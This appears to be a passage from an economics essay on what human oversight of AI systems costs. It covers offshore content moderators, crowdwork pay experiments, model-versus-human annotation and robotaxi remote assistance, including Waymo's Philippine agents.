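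Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg studied how offshoring affects wages at home. They found that a fall in the cost of offshoring works like a rise in the productivity of the home workers whose tasks can move, because the firm also saves on every task already abroad and so has reason to expand. By the same reasoning, a lower average cost per oversight check lets deployers buy more checks and launch products that would lose money at American rates.

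If the wage gap closed, total hours of oversight would fall, partly because some products that rely on low-wage reviewers would leave the market. When a shop camera that depends on a watcher in Antananarivo is withdrawn, those hours of oversight end, but no AI system is left unchecked. The number of reviews per output and the time spent on each are therefore better measures of protection than total hours.

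The model also assumes that distance adds hours to the work, which the client pays for. In moderation, distance can cause mistakes instead. A moderator who doesn't recognise a local insult won't spend longer on the post, so the client's bill will be the same.

### Monopsony and wage floors

The Hicks-Marshall rules assume that a vendor can hire as many reviewers as it wants at the going wage. Under monopsony, workers have so few other options that the employer has some power to set the wage. A moderate pay rise can then increase the number of reviewers employed instead of reducing it.

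Suppose a vendor employs 100 reviewers at $2 an hour, each worth $4 an hour to the vendor, in a town where a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more staff. To hire one more person, the vendor must offer $2.02 and pay the other 100 an extra 2 cents each. The new reviewer would cost $4.02 an hour, more than they are worth, so the vendor stops at 100. With a minimum wage of $2.50, hiring another person no longer raises the others' pay, because everyone must already get $2.50. At that wage 125 people want the job, and the vendor hires them all because each brings in more than they cost. If the minimum wage were above $4, the vendor would lose money on every reviewer and hire nobody. In practice employment would fall more gradually, because some reviewers are worth more to the vendor than others.

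In this situation, the vendor holds back on hiring to keep wages down, which causes both low pay and limited oversight. A wage floor could increase the number of reviews. The hypothesis that oversight depends on cheap labour would be wrong for that vendor over a range of wages.

Manning (2021), in *Monopsony in labor markets*, reviews growing evidence that employers in general have considerable power of this kind. It is less clear how much power vendors have over offshore reviewers. Moderators who relocated to Accra and live in the vendor's housing would find it hard to leave. Egyptian platform workers, nearly half of whom have another job, may be freer to turn tasks down. Low pay alone can't show how much power a vendor has. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, warns that even a proven gap between what workers are paid and what they bring in is not necessarily a sign of inefficiency.

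The argument weakens further when work can cross borders. *Monopsony Power, Offshoring, and a European Minimum Wage* (Egger, Kreickemeier and Wrona, 2024) models two identical countries whose firms have monopsony power. Firms offshore some work even though wages start out equal, because splitting their hiring between two places keeps pay lower in both. Trade costs make the foreign plants smaller and lower-paying, so a modest minimum wage affects only them. It raises offshore employment for the same reason the $2.50 floor did in the town. Raising the minimum further reduces offshoring and eventually ends it.

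Their minimum wage applies equally in both countries. A minimum in Ghana alone would probably be less favourable, because the client could move to Kenya or Madagascar if its bill rose by more than the cost of moving. Whether the bill rises depends on who keeps the surplus, which is $2 an hour per reviewer in the example. A vendor that keeps the surplus can pay the higher wage out of its margin, but if the client has already bargained the price down, the client bears the whole increase and has the least reason to stay.

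### When dearer labour leads to automation

A general rise in wages encourages companies to use AI, even if AI needs human checking. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares a person who does a task in one hour with an AI system that needs some computing plus v hours of human review and correction. If v is below 1, the AI method uses less labour, so a wage rise adds less to its cost than to the cost of having a person do the task. Both authors work for micro1, which supplies human data to AI developers and so has an interest in the demand for it.

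The answer changes if only the overseers' pay rises. Suppose a task takes either one hour of work by an American paid $25 an hour, or an AI system plus 12 minutes of human review. The review costs 80 cents if the overseer earns $4 an hour and $5 if the overseer is an American earning $25. Even with the American overseer, AI is cheaper as long as computing costs less than $20. More expensive oversight barely weakens the case for AI here, and a deployer would probably pay for it.

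If the system needs two hours of review for each hour of work it replaces, the offshore overseer costs $8, which leaves up to $17 for computing. An American overseer would cost $50, and the AI system could not compete even if computing were free. Automation that takes more human time can still make sense for jobs that someone would otherwise have to do on the spot, such as guarding a shop, because the technology lets a person abroad do most of the work. Products like this are the most exposed to a rise in offshore wages.

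A deployer can also automate the review. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies often automate only part of a task. Moving an AI system from good accuracy to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so it is often cheapest to stop early and have people handle the rest. The paper estimates these costs for 420 visual tasks in American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to set the accuracy each task requires. It estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay attached to these tasks, mostly through partial automation.

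People do a smaller share of the work when one system serves many firms, because the firms can split the development cost. Li and colleagues found that firms which adopt AI under those conditions typically automate the large majority of the task. Big platforms and developers of general-purpose models seem closer to this case than to that of a single firm. For them, higher wages would lead to more automation, leaving people with a small set of hard cases. This assumes that the firm wants the required accuracy. A firm that will accept more errors can automate sooner.

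Higher wages may also affect which technologies people invent. Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) gives historical examples. Mills in 18th-century Britain, where wages were high, adopted the spinning jenny faster than mills in France or India. China had a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp in the 14th century, but spinners later abandoned it and did not use it for cotton, possibly because labour was cheap. By analogy, low wages for moderators could delay automated moderation.

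Acemoglu shows that scarce labour encourages a new technology only if the technology reduces what an additional worker contributes, and discourages it if the technology increases that contribution. An AI reviewer that takes over a moderator's queue reduces what an additional moderator contributes. Software that helps a moderator judge videos more accurately may increase it, in which case companies would have less reason to build the software if they employed fewer moderators.

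Two features of AI oversight complicate the analogy with spinning. Developers build large language models for a market much bigger than the one for moderation, so pay in Accra can have little effect on how fast the models improve, though it may affect when a platform starts using them. Cheap labour also makes it cheaper to collect reviewers' decisions as training data, which can speed up automation. Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti find a similar reversal in *Offshoring and Directed Technical Change*, a general model of trade in which offshoring and new technology are substitutes in the short run and complements in the long run.

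### Cost disease

Oversight can strain a deployer's budget even if wages don't rise. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did a century earlier. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity grows, or they would leave. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

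Human review resembles the string quartet in Baumol's account of cost disease, whose productivity barely grows, while computing is an extreme case of an industry whose productivity grows quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a figure of a fourfold fall each year in the cost of running a given AI workload, which would cut the cost of a $1 billion job to about $250,000 in six years. It also notes that the cost could fall more slowly if companies use much of their new computing capacity for research.

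Suppose that 1,000 outputs cost $1 to produce, with 8 cents for human review at $4 an hour and 92 cents for computing. If only the cost of computing changes, it falls to 23 cents after one year, and review makes up about a quarter of the total. After three years, computing costs just over a cent and review makes up 85% of the total. With American reviewers at $25 an hour, review would cost 52 cents.

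The growing share does not by itself make oversight less affordable. The service now costs 10 cents to provide instead of a dollar, so a deployer who can still charge a dollar is better off than before. But if competitors pass on their savings, the price may fall towards 10 cents. A wage rise that once added a few per cent to costs could then nearly double them, giving the deployer a much stronger reason to cut the checks. Customers who get used to the lower price may not know that the old one included those checks.

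Offshoring lowers the wage in this calculation, but it doesn't make a reviewer faster, and pay in the Philippines or Kenya should rise as their economies grow. Oversight's share of total costs rises more slowly if better models need fewer reviews per output. It may also rise more slowly if deployers spend their savings on larger models, which would keep computing costs from falling.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a related "verification cost disease" among experts. In its model, the cost of a check is the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the truth is known, divided by the checker's experience. Experience speeds up the work but also raises the wage. If a specialist takes half as long as a novice and charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more. This matters most for medical, legal or scientific answers, where a cheaper reviewer may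 be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

### When other people bear the harm

Most of these predictions assume that a deployer loses money when oversight is poor. Such a deployer has a reason to keep useful checks even at a higher wage. But often much of the harm falls on others, such as a pedestrian, the target of a threat, or someone who follows bad medical advice. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

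*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a firm at risk of data breaches deploys more AI than would be best for society, because it counts only its own part of the loss. The firm's expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of a breach and L is the damage to the firm. Society's expected loss is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the harm to others as a multiple of the damage to the firm. If e is 4, the firm bears a fifth of the total harm.

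The same reasoning applies to buying reviews. In the earlier example, one review costs about 4 cents at $4 an hour and 26 cents at $25. Suppose one review in a hundred prevents $50 of harm, which makes the average review worth 50 cents to society.

| Share of the harm the deployer bears | Value of a review to the deployer | Buys it at $4 an hour? | Buys it at $25 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 cents | Yes | Yes |
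| A fifth | 10 cents | Yes | No |
| A twentieth | 2.5 cents | No | No |

The review depends on cheap labour only in the middle row. A deployer who bears all of the harm would pay for it at the American rate, and one who bears hardly any would skip it even at offshore prices. In practice reviews differ in value, so few deployers would stop reviewing altogether. But a deployer who bears a fifth of the harm skips every review that prevents less than five times its cost in damage, whatever the wage. Lower offshore wages partly offset this by making reviews cheaper, but deployers still bear only part of the harm.

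More human review isn't always better for society. Moderators who watch violent material can suffer harm that the client doesn't pay for, and wrongly deleting a post also does harm. Where the material is traumatic, a model that reviews it as well as a moderator would be preferable even if it cost somewhat more. For the same reason, withdrawing a product that nobody can check at a reasonable cost may be a good outcome.

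Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the deployer's side. In their model, a firm weighs spending on verification against the liability it expects from unverified output. As that liability approaches zero, the verification budget falls to the lowest feasible level. Insurance requirements, disclosure rules and reputational damage can raise the budget. On these assumptions, holding deployers liable for harm could do more to preserve oversight than keeping wages low.

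Liability works only if someone can connect the harm to a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues this for software agents that place orders or take other actions. Outsourcing makes the connection harder to prove because it divides the decision among several parties. If a moderator approves a threatening video after 20 seconds and someone gets hurt, the platform wrote the rule, the vendor may have set the pace, and the moderator made the choice. A court would need records of all three, and the injured person is unlikely to have any of them.

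## Experiments on pay, review quality and replacement by models

An experiment on a large online labour market comes closest to testing what clients do when remote labour becomes more expensive. Horton (2017), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, analysed 159,656 openings for hourly jobs, including data entry, customer service and web research. The platform set a minimum wage of $2, $3 or $4 an hour for a random quarter of the openings and none for the rest. Applicants who bid below the minimum saw a message asking for a higher bid. The platform did not tell employers or workers about the experiment, so employers with a minimum wage saw much the same applicants as other employers, but at higher prices.

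### How employers responded to a wage floor

The $4 floor lowered the share of openings that led to a hire by only 2 percentage points, from 35%. The effect was larger for openings that Horton predicted would pay less than $5 an hour. In that group, the chance of a hire fell by about 10%, and employers who hired paid roughly 40% more per hour for over 25% fewer hours. Together, the two declines reduced hours per opening by about a third. That implies an elasticity of labour demand close to 1, similar to the long-run estimates for British plants and coal mines.

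Horton estimates that a change in who was hired can explain about half of the fall in hours. Under the $4 floor, employers in the low-paying group chose people whose past pay had been about 15% higher, and such people tend to finish sooner. If the estimate is right, the work done per opening fell by about a fifth. A client that hires faster reviewers can keep its review rate while buying less of their time, so a fall in paid hours overstates the loss of checking.

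The $4 floor also shifted some work to the United States. In the low-paying group, it raised the American share of hires from 7% to over 10% and lowered the Bangladeshi share from 21% to 18%, while the Indian and Filipino shares barely changed. A floor attached to a job posting applies wherever the worker lives, unlike a national minimum wage, so it removes part of the advantage of hiring where wages are lowest. Horton also found no sign that employers with a $4 floor reposted their jobs on a rival platform that had a lower minimum.

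After the experiment, the platform imposed a $3 minimum on everyone. Compared with the same season a year earlier, hourly pay rose by 10% to 15% and hours per job fell by about 6%, but employers filled as large a share of their openings as before. Workers who had been bidding under $3 raised their bids and got hired much less often. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Horton 2025) also reports that employers posted far fewer of the jobs that the minimum would have affected. In terms of the five responses, some clients paid more and others withdrew before the hiring stage.

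Little of this work was oversight, and half the contracts lasted about a week or less. A small business can do without a list of sales leads more easily than a platform can stop reviewing its moderation queue, at least where outsiders would notice. Horton's result is therefore probably a better guide to optional checks than to those that regulators or advertisers require.

### Wage-setting power on Mechanical Turk

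Mechanical Turk was a better place to look for monopsony than the market Horton studied, because clients set the price instead of choosing among bids. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly workers responded when one client paid more. They collected records of over 600,000 batches of tasks and used machine learning to compare batches with similar wording, size and time limits. Paying 10% more shortened the time a batch took to fill by less than 1%.

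Comparisons like this can miss something that makes a task unpleasant, so they also reanalysed five experiments that had randomised pay. In one, 1,800 workers saw the same job, deciding whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, for 3, 4 or 5 cents. Of the 600 workers offered 3 cents, 357 took the job, compared with 371 of the 600 offered 5 cents. On average across the five experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, a 1% rise in pay attracted 0.14% more labour.

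In the standard theory, an employer that uses all its power over wages pays workers a share e/(1 + e) of what they bring in, where e is this elasticity. The vendor in the earlier example faced an elasticity of 1, so it paid $2 for work worth $4. At an elasticity of 0.14, the share is 12%. Dube and colleagues use a fuller formula, which also covers persuading workers to stay on a task, and estimate the share at under 20%. On that estimate, a client could pay several times as much for a task and still gain from the work.

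That is only limited evidence that microtask oversight could survive higher wages, because it assumes clients push pay as low as they profitably can and it predates cheap model reviewers. A label is worth no more to a client than the price of the best substitute, so a task worth 25 cents in 2016 might be worth a fraction of a cent now. The finding is consistent with Horton's, because employers on the platform Horton studied mostly wanted one person for one project and either accepted or rejected the worker's price. They therefore had no reason to limit hiring to keep pay down, which is the reason a wage floor would remove.

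### Whether higher pay buys better judgement

A pay rise would be easier to justify on safety grounds if it made reviewers more accurate. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers earned a fixed sum per task and could do as many tasks as they wished. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but did not improve the quality of their work. Mason and Watts thought the cause was anchoring: people who earned more also believed their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded. Paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than paying by the piece.

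Horton cites a field experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues, in a similar online market, in which higher wages alone had no discernible effect on productivity. This fits with how employers behaved under the wage floor: they got more for their money by choosing different people, which is little help to a client who raises pay for its existing staff.

Bonuses for good work have a better record. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses improved quality on some tasks, and that the exact threshold for earning one made little difference. One experiment split 800 workers into four equal groups. The first earned 50 cents, the second earned 50 cents plus a surprise dollar, the third could earn a bonus for performance, and the fourth earned $1.50 from the start. This design can separate the effect of higher pay from the effect of tying pay to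 performance.

Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) describes a study in which John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared many incentives for people rating online material. Workers without a special incentive averaged 2.08 right answers. Two schemes raised the average by almost half an answer, a little over 20%. One docked pay when a worker disagreed with others. The other, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Appeals to social motives had no measurable effect.

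Pay that depends on other people's answers could backfire in moderation. If one moderator in a team recognises a new slur and the others don't, that moderator loses money despite being right. The scheme works best on cases that most of the team would get right anyway.

None of these workers was checking an AI system, and results from tasks that take minutes are weak evidence of how well people judge posts after months of watching violent videos. Higher pay may also keep experienced moderators from leaving, an effect that one-off tasks cannot measure. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that moderators on $3 an hour judge posts badly because of the wage itself, or that doubling it would make them much more accurate.

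A client can also spend the money on more reviewers per item. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Colleagues who share a rulebook and a culture make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Pinterest treats a three-person majority as a trustworthy baseline in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). Three reviewers at $4 an hour cost $12 an hour, less than half the cost of one at $25. The main benefit of lower wages for accuracy may be that clients can afford second and third opinions.

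### Model reviewers against people

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of people and language models as annotators, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost under $0.003, about a thirtieth of the human price.

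The human benchmark in this comparison was weak. Two Mechanical Turk workers gave the same text the same label only 56% of the time, against 79% for two trained students. Gilardi and colleagues had restricted the task to workers in the United States with good approval records, but American pay did not buy reliable labels. The accuracy scores also left out every text on which the trained students disagreed, which were probably the hardest ones. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) cites warnings from later work that models can label inconsistently and that success on one task doesn't carry over to the next.

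*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger human team. The study comes from Zefr, a company that works on brand safety, or keeping advertisements away from material the advertiser dislikes. Professional reviewers and six models judged 1,500 social media videos for drugs and alcohol, for death and conflict, or for children's content. Reviewers watched at most the first 60 seconds of each video. In the table, precision is the share of flagged videos that were risky, and recall is the share of risky videos that were flagged.

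| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost for 1,500 videos | Break-even hourly cost at 1 minute a video | At 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 | | |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 | $1.11 | $0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 | $0.99 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 | $16.77 | $8.39 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | $459 | $18.35 | $9.17 |

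### The break-even wage

The last two columns give the loaded hourly cost at which a person and the model cost the same per decision. In the terms of the earlier formula, that cost is

w* = m × u / t

where m is the model's cost per decision, t is the hours a person needs and u is the share of paid time spent reviewing. The table sets u at 1. If reviewers spend 80% of their paid time on videos, every figure falls by a fifth. Levi and colleagues give neither the hourly rate nor the average review time, so the one and two minutes are assumptions. At one minute a video, their $974 would mean $39 an hour, and at two minutes $19.

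At these prices, GPT-4o cost 28 cents a video, while an offshore reviewer with a loaded cost of $4 an hour would cost under 7 cents if each video took one minute. At the $12.50 an hour that Sama charged OpenAI, a reviewer would be cheaper than the model at one minute per video but more expensive at two. Switching to GPT-4o could have saved money for a client with an American team, but might not have for one with a Kenyan vendor.

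The small models give the opposite result, because their break-even cost is below even the $1.22 an hour that Egyptian platform workers earn and the $1.59 that Appen pays in Cavite, before any vendor adds its costs. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite was also no less accurate overall than the larger Gemini model. If prices for the same workload fall by a factor of four each year, as in the estimate behind the cost-disease example, GPT-4o's break-even cost at one minute drops from $16.77 to about $4 after one year and $1 after two.

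Labelling text costs even less. ChatGPT cost 0.3 cents a label in 2023, so a person taking 20 seconds a decision would have to work for 54 cents an hour to match its price. The lowest human price in *CrowdAgent* (2025), from a Chinese crowdsourcing platform, is 1.5 cents for a simple label, five times what ChatGPT cost. The choice of model can affect the cost as much as the choice of country. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), one round of work on a biomedical dataset cost $1.73 with GPT-5, 10 cents with Gemini and under 6 cents with DeepSeek. Specialist human annotators still produced the best labels.

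Evidence from daily use points the same way. Pinterest samples what its users see and has a model label it, to estimate how often people come across content that breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Pinterest employees, reports that using the model cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%. To match that, human reviewers would have to cost a twentieth of what they do now, or 63 cents an hour if Pinterest pays Sama's old rate. On test sets that policy experts had checked, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of the human reviewers'.

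Pinterest used much of the saving to measure violations daily instead of monthly or quarterly, and it now labels over a million items a day. People write the instructions, label the test sets and check a random sample of the model's work. Pinterest never uses these labels to remove posts, so a single mistake does little harm. The same accuracy might not be good enough for deciding what stays online.

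Break-even figures do not include the cost of preparing a model for a job. If writing instructions and building an expert test set for one policy in one language costs $20,000, this adds almost nothing to the cost of each decision when spread over 100 million decisions. Over a million decisions, it adds 2 cents to each and raises the break-even cost for a 20-second text decision from 54 cents an hour to $4.14. Offshore reviewers may therefore remain cheaper than a model for a small language on a small platform.

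### The price of an extra mistake

Once a model is cheaper than any human wage, people keep the work only if their judgement is worth the extra cost. In the brand-safety test, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite missed about 41 of the 823 risky videos and wrongly flagged about 117 safe ones. People missed about 25 and wrongly flagged about 16. Human review led to about 117 fewer mistakes in total and cost $946 more, or about $8 for each mistake avoided.

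The price of avoiding a mistake depends heavily on the wage. At one minute a video, reviewers at $4 an hour would cost $100 for the whole set, or 62 cents for each mistake avoided. At $12.50 an hour, each avoided mistake would cost $2.43. A deployer who loses $1 from a typical mistake would therefore keep the $4 reviewers and replace the $12.50 ones. The wage difference keeps human review in place when a mistake costs the deployer between 62 cents and $2.43. If a mistake costs $50, human review is worth paying for even at American wages, and if it costs 10 cents, even the $4 reviewers are too expensive.

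Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than these models did, so using people to avoid each mistake would cost more. If a model made only 20 more mistakes than the human team, avoiding each one would cost $3.60 with the $4 reviewers and about $47 at the study's original price for human review.

A deployer can also have a model screen everything and people check only what it flags. If 1% of 10,000 videos are risky and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite makes errors at the same rates as in the test, it would flag about 95 of the 100 risky videos and roughly 1,700 safe ones.

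| Arrangement for 10,000 videos | At $4 an hour | At $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| People check every video for one minute | $667 | $4,167 |
| A model checks every video and people check its flags | $305 | $937 |

American reviewers who check only the videos a model flags cost about 40% more than offshore reviewers who watch everything. Without the model, they would cost six times as much as the offshore reviewers. By these figures, the filter saves the client most of what lower offshore wages used to save. The model misses about five risky videos, which no reviewer then sees, while people checking everything would miss about three. The safe videos in the test came from risky categories and were probably harder to classify than average, so a real feed should produce fewer false flags and cost even less to review.

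The wage also affects which cases a model should pass to a person. If the person always gets the answer right, the model should pass on a case when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. A 20-second review costs 7 cents at $12.50 an hour and 14 cents at $25. If a mistake costs $1, the model should pass on any case it has more than a 7% chance of getting wrong at the lower wage, and more than 14% at the higher one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests handover rules with reviews that cost 40% to 90% as much as a mistake. At those ratios, people would see only cases the model was quite likely to get wrong.

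### Rare violations, languages and context

Most accuracy tests make models look more accurate than they would be in use, because the tests contain so many violations. More than half the brand-safety videos were risky, whereas on a real platform a violation may be one item in a thousand. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are wrong. Rare violations affect human reviewers' flags in the same way, but when a model acts alone at scale, nobody catches its false flags.

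*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, which used ordinary posts. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. About 0.3% were hateful. No model could remove most of the hate without also removing a lot of legitimate speech. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but only by wrongly flagging a far larger number of other tweets. It worked from instructions alone, and stronger models have come out since, so models can probably do better now.

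Performance was worst in non-European languages. Levi and colleagues also found more errors outside English. Every model in their test flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two also flagged a lawn-care video called "grass dealer". On Twitter, models confused hate speech with plain rudeness and with posts that quoted an insult to criticise it. Human reviewers also made mistakes. One of Zefr's reviewers failed to mark a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter as violent, though every model did.

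Models also do worse on new events. Gilardi and colleagues asked ChatGPT which tweets were about content moderation. It agreed with the students on 70% of tweets from 2020 and 2021, but on only 59% of those from January 2023, because many of the newer tweets discussed account suspensions that its instructions didn't cover. A better prompt might have fixed this, but someone first has to notice that the material has changed. At Pinterest, experts study violating posts that keep turning up in the samples and decide whether they are a new threat, a gap in the policy or a mistake by the model. This work is small in volume and hard to give to the cheapest bidder.

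Although the models classified hate poorly, they ranked it well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best older classifiers scored highest. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working down a ranked list of tweets, with fast-spreading ones placed near the top. With the number of moderators that Twitter had reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Moderating Arabic would have taken at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result.

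They then estimated the cost of a larger team paid $20 an hour, adjusted for purchasing power in each country. This is close to the $18 to $22 minimum that Facebook set for American moderators in 2019. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. In German it would have cost $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under German law at the time. Doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue.

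These costs rise in proportion to the wage. At double the wage, moderating English would cost 2.6% of revenue and moderating the eight languages almost 16%, so cheap labour matters a good deal for covering every language but rather little for covering English. Yet 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after posting, and English was no exception. Twitter could have paid for much better English moderation at American wages but did not, which suggests that the price of labour was not the main obstacle. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after a post appears, but it also assumes a more laborious review than platforms probably use, so the true cost could be lower.

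### Agreement with cheap labels

Almost all of these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, which is a poor measure of accuracy if the people who supplied the labels were hurried or poorly trained. If annotators answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agrees with them on 86% of items. A model that copies all their mistakes agrees on 100% but is right only 90% of the time, so a client who chooses the model with the higher agreement score gets the less accurate reviewer.

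The human scores can be too generous for the same reason. Zefr's reviewers supplied the labels, and a senior colleague then checked a sample to measure their accuracy. The colleague probably shared the reviewers' training and their reading of the rules, and so would have missed some errors they had in common.

Better labels cost more. Tonneau and colleagues paid three native speakers to label each tweet, and even they agreed only moderately on what counted as hate. Pinterest has policy experts label its test sets and requires a new model to match the majority vote of three people before it goes into use. A deployer can save that money by testing a model against decisions that offshore reviewers made in 20 seconds each. It may then find high agreement and replace the reviewers with a model that repeats their mistakes, leaving nobody to catch them.

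## Remote assistance for robotaxis and robots

The cost of human oversight is easiest to estimate for robotaxis, because Waymo has published the size of its remote team and the number of rides it sells. Dividing the team's size by the number of rides gives the paid labour per ride, even though Waymo does not disclose the review rate. Less public information is available about delivery robots, shop robots and drive-through ordering systems, but some of them need far more human help.

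### How a robotaxi gets help

Waymo's driving software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when the car could confidently continue on its own. According to McNamara's letter to Senator Markey, the system then looks for an available agent certified for that type of request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is occupied or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle.

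The car's software usually resolves the question before the agent replies. If the reply arrives in time, the software checks it against current sensor data. In one of Waymo's example videos, the agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, then rejoins the road when the agent proposes it.

If nobody answers or the connection fails, the car should pull over somewhere safe. It should do the same after a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it.

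Other companies divide the work a little differently. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending a request, which includes a proposed plan for the agent to approve or change. Zoox's staff answer requests and also monitor the fleet. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort. Even Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained American agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

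### Seven companies' answers to Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies that run autonomous vehicles. Markey's office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that they could mislead because companies measure them differently. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Those percentages are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the total fell.

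| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported one-way delay | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
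| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Only with the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office treats the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from abroad as evidence that distance adds risk. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time. It could travel 67 metres if the agent takes five seconds to study the scene, so the agent's response time matters far more. Motional's pictures also take longer to reach an agent in Las Vegas than Waymo's median delay for its centres abroad. As long as the car stays in control, network delay seems a weak reason to object to overseas staff. For remote driving, however, Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous.

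The objection about licences is harder to dismiss. Waymo requires its Philippine agents to hold a Philippine driving licence, while the other companies require an American one, except for a few Motional staff with disabilities. Waymo says that its overseas agents have upper-intermediate English, learn the local road rules and retrain every six months, and that it withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. This training is relevant to competence, one of the four conditions for a review that is more than nominal. Waymo could compare error rates between its centres to test whether the training makes up for the lack of an American licence. It measures each agent's correctness and handling time but has not published the results.

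### What the assistants cost per ride

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles providing over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. Around half of its agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, including everyone on the team that handles collisions. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride.

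If the loaded hourly cost is $30 in the United States and $8 in the Philippines, and each country supplies half the hours, remote assistance costs about $0.56 a ride. It would cost $0.88 a ride if all the staff were in the United States.

Job advertisements suggest that $30 is too low. Uber offers $25.90 an hour for a similar job in Phoenix, and May Mobility's *Remote Assistance Specialist* (2026) advertises $55,000 to $70,000 a year in Michigan, or about $26 to $34 an hour. If benefits, equipment and management add 40% to these wages, the total cost is $36 to $47 an hour. The Philippine rate of $8 is much less certain. It is plausible for an hour bought through a vendor, given Appen's $1.59 wage in Cavite and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama in Kenya, but neither of those figures was for this job.

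| Assumed hourly cost (US / Philippines) | Current mix, per ride | All-US team, per ride | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 / $8, illustrative | $0.56 | $0.88 | $0.32 |
| $36 / $8, Uber's wage plus 40% | $0.65 | $1.06 | $0.41 |
| $36 / $12.50, with Sama's billed rate | $0.71 | $1.06 | $0.35 |
| $47 / $8, May Mobility's top wage plus 40% | $0.81 | $1.38 | $0.57 |

The price-comparison firm Obi put Waymo's average fare in San Francisco at about $20 in 2025. At that fare, moving the Philippine work to the United States would cost 1.6% to 2.9% of revenue per ride. Passengers might not notice a fare increase of that size, and Waymo's American rivals already pay US wages. Waymo's remote assistance appears to be affordable even without lower Philippine wages.

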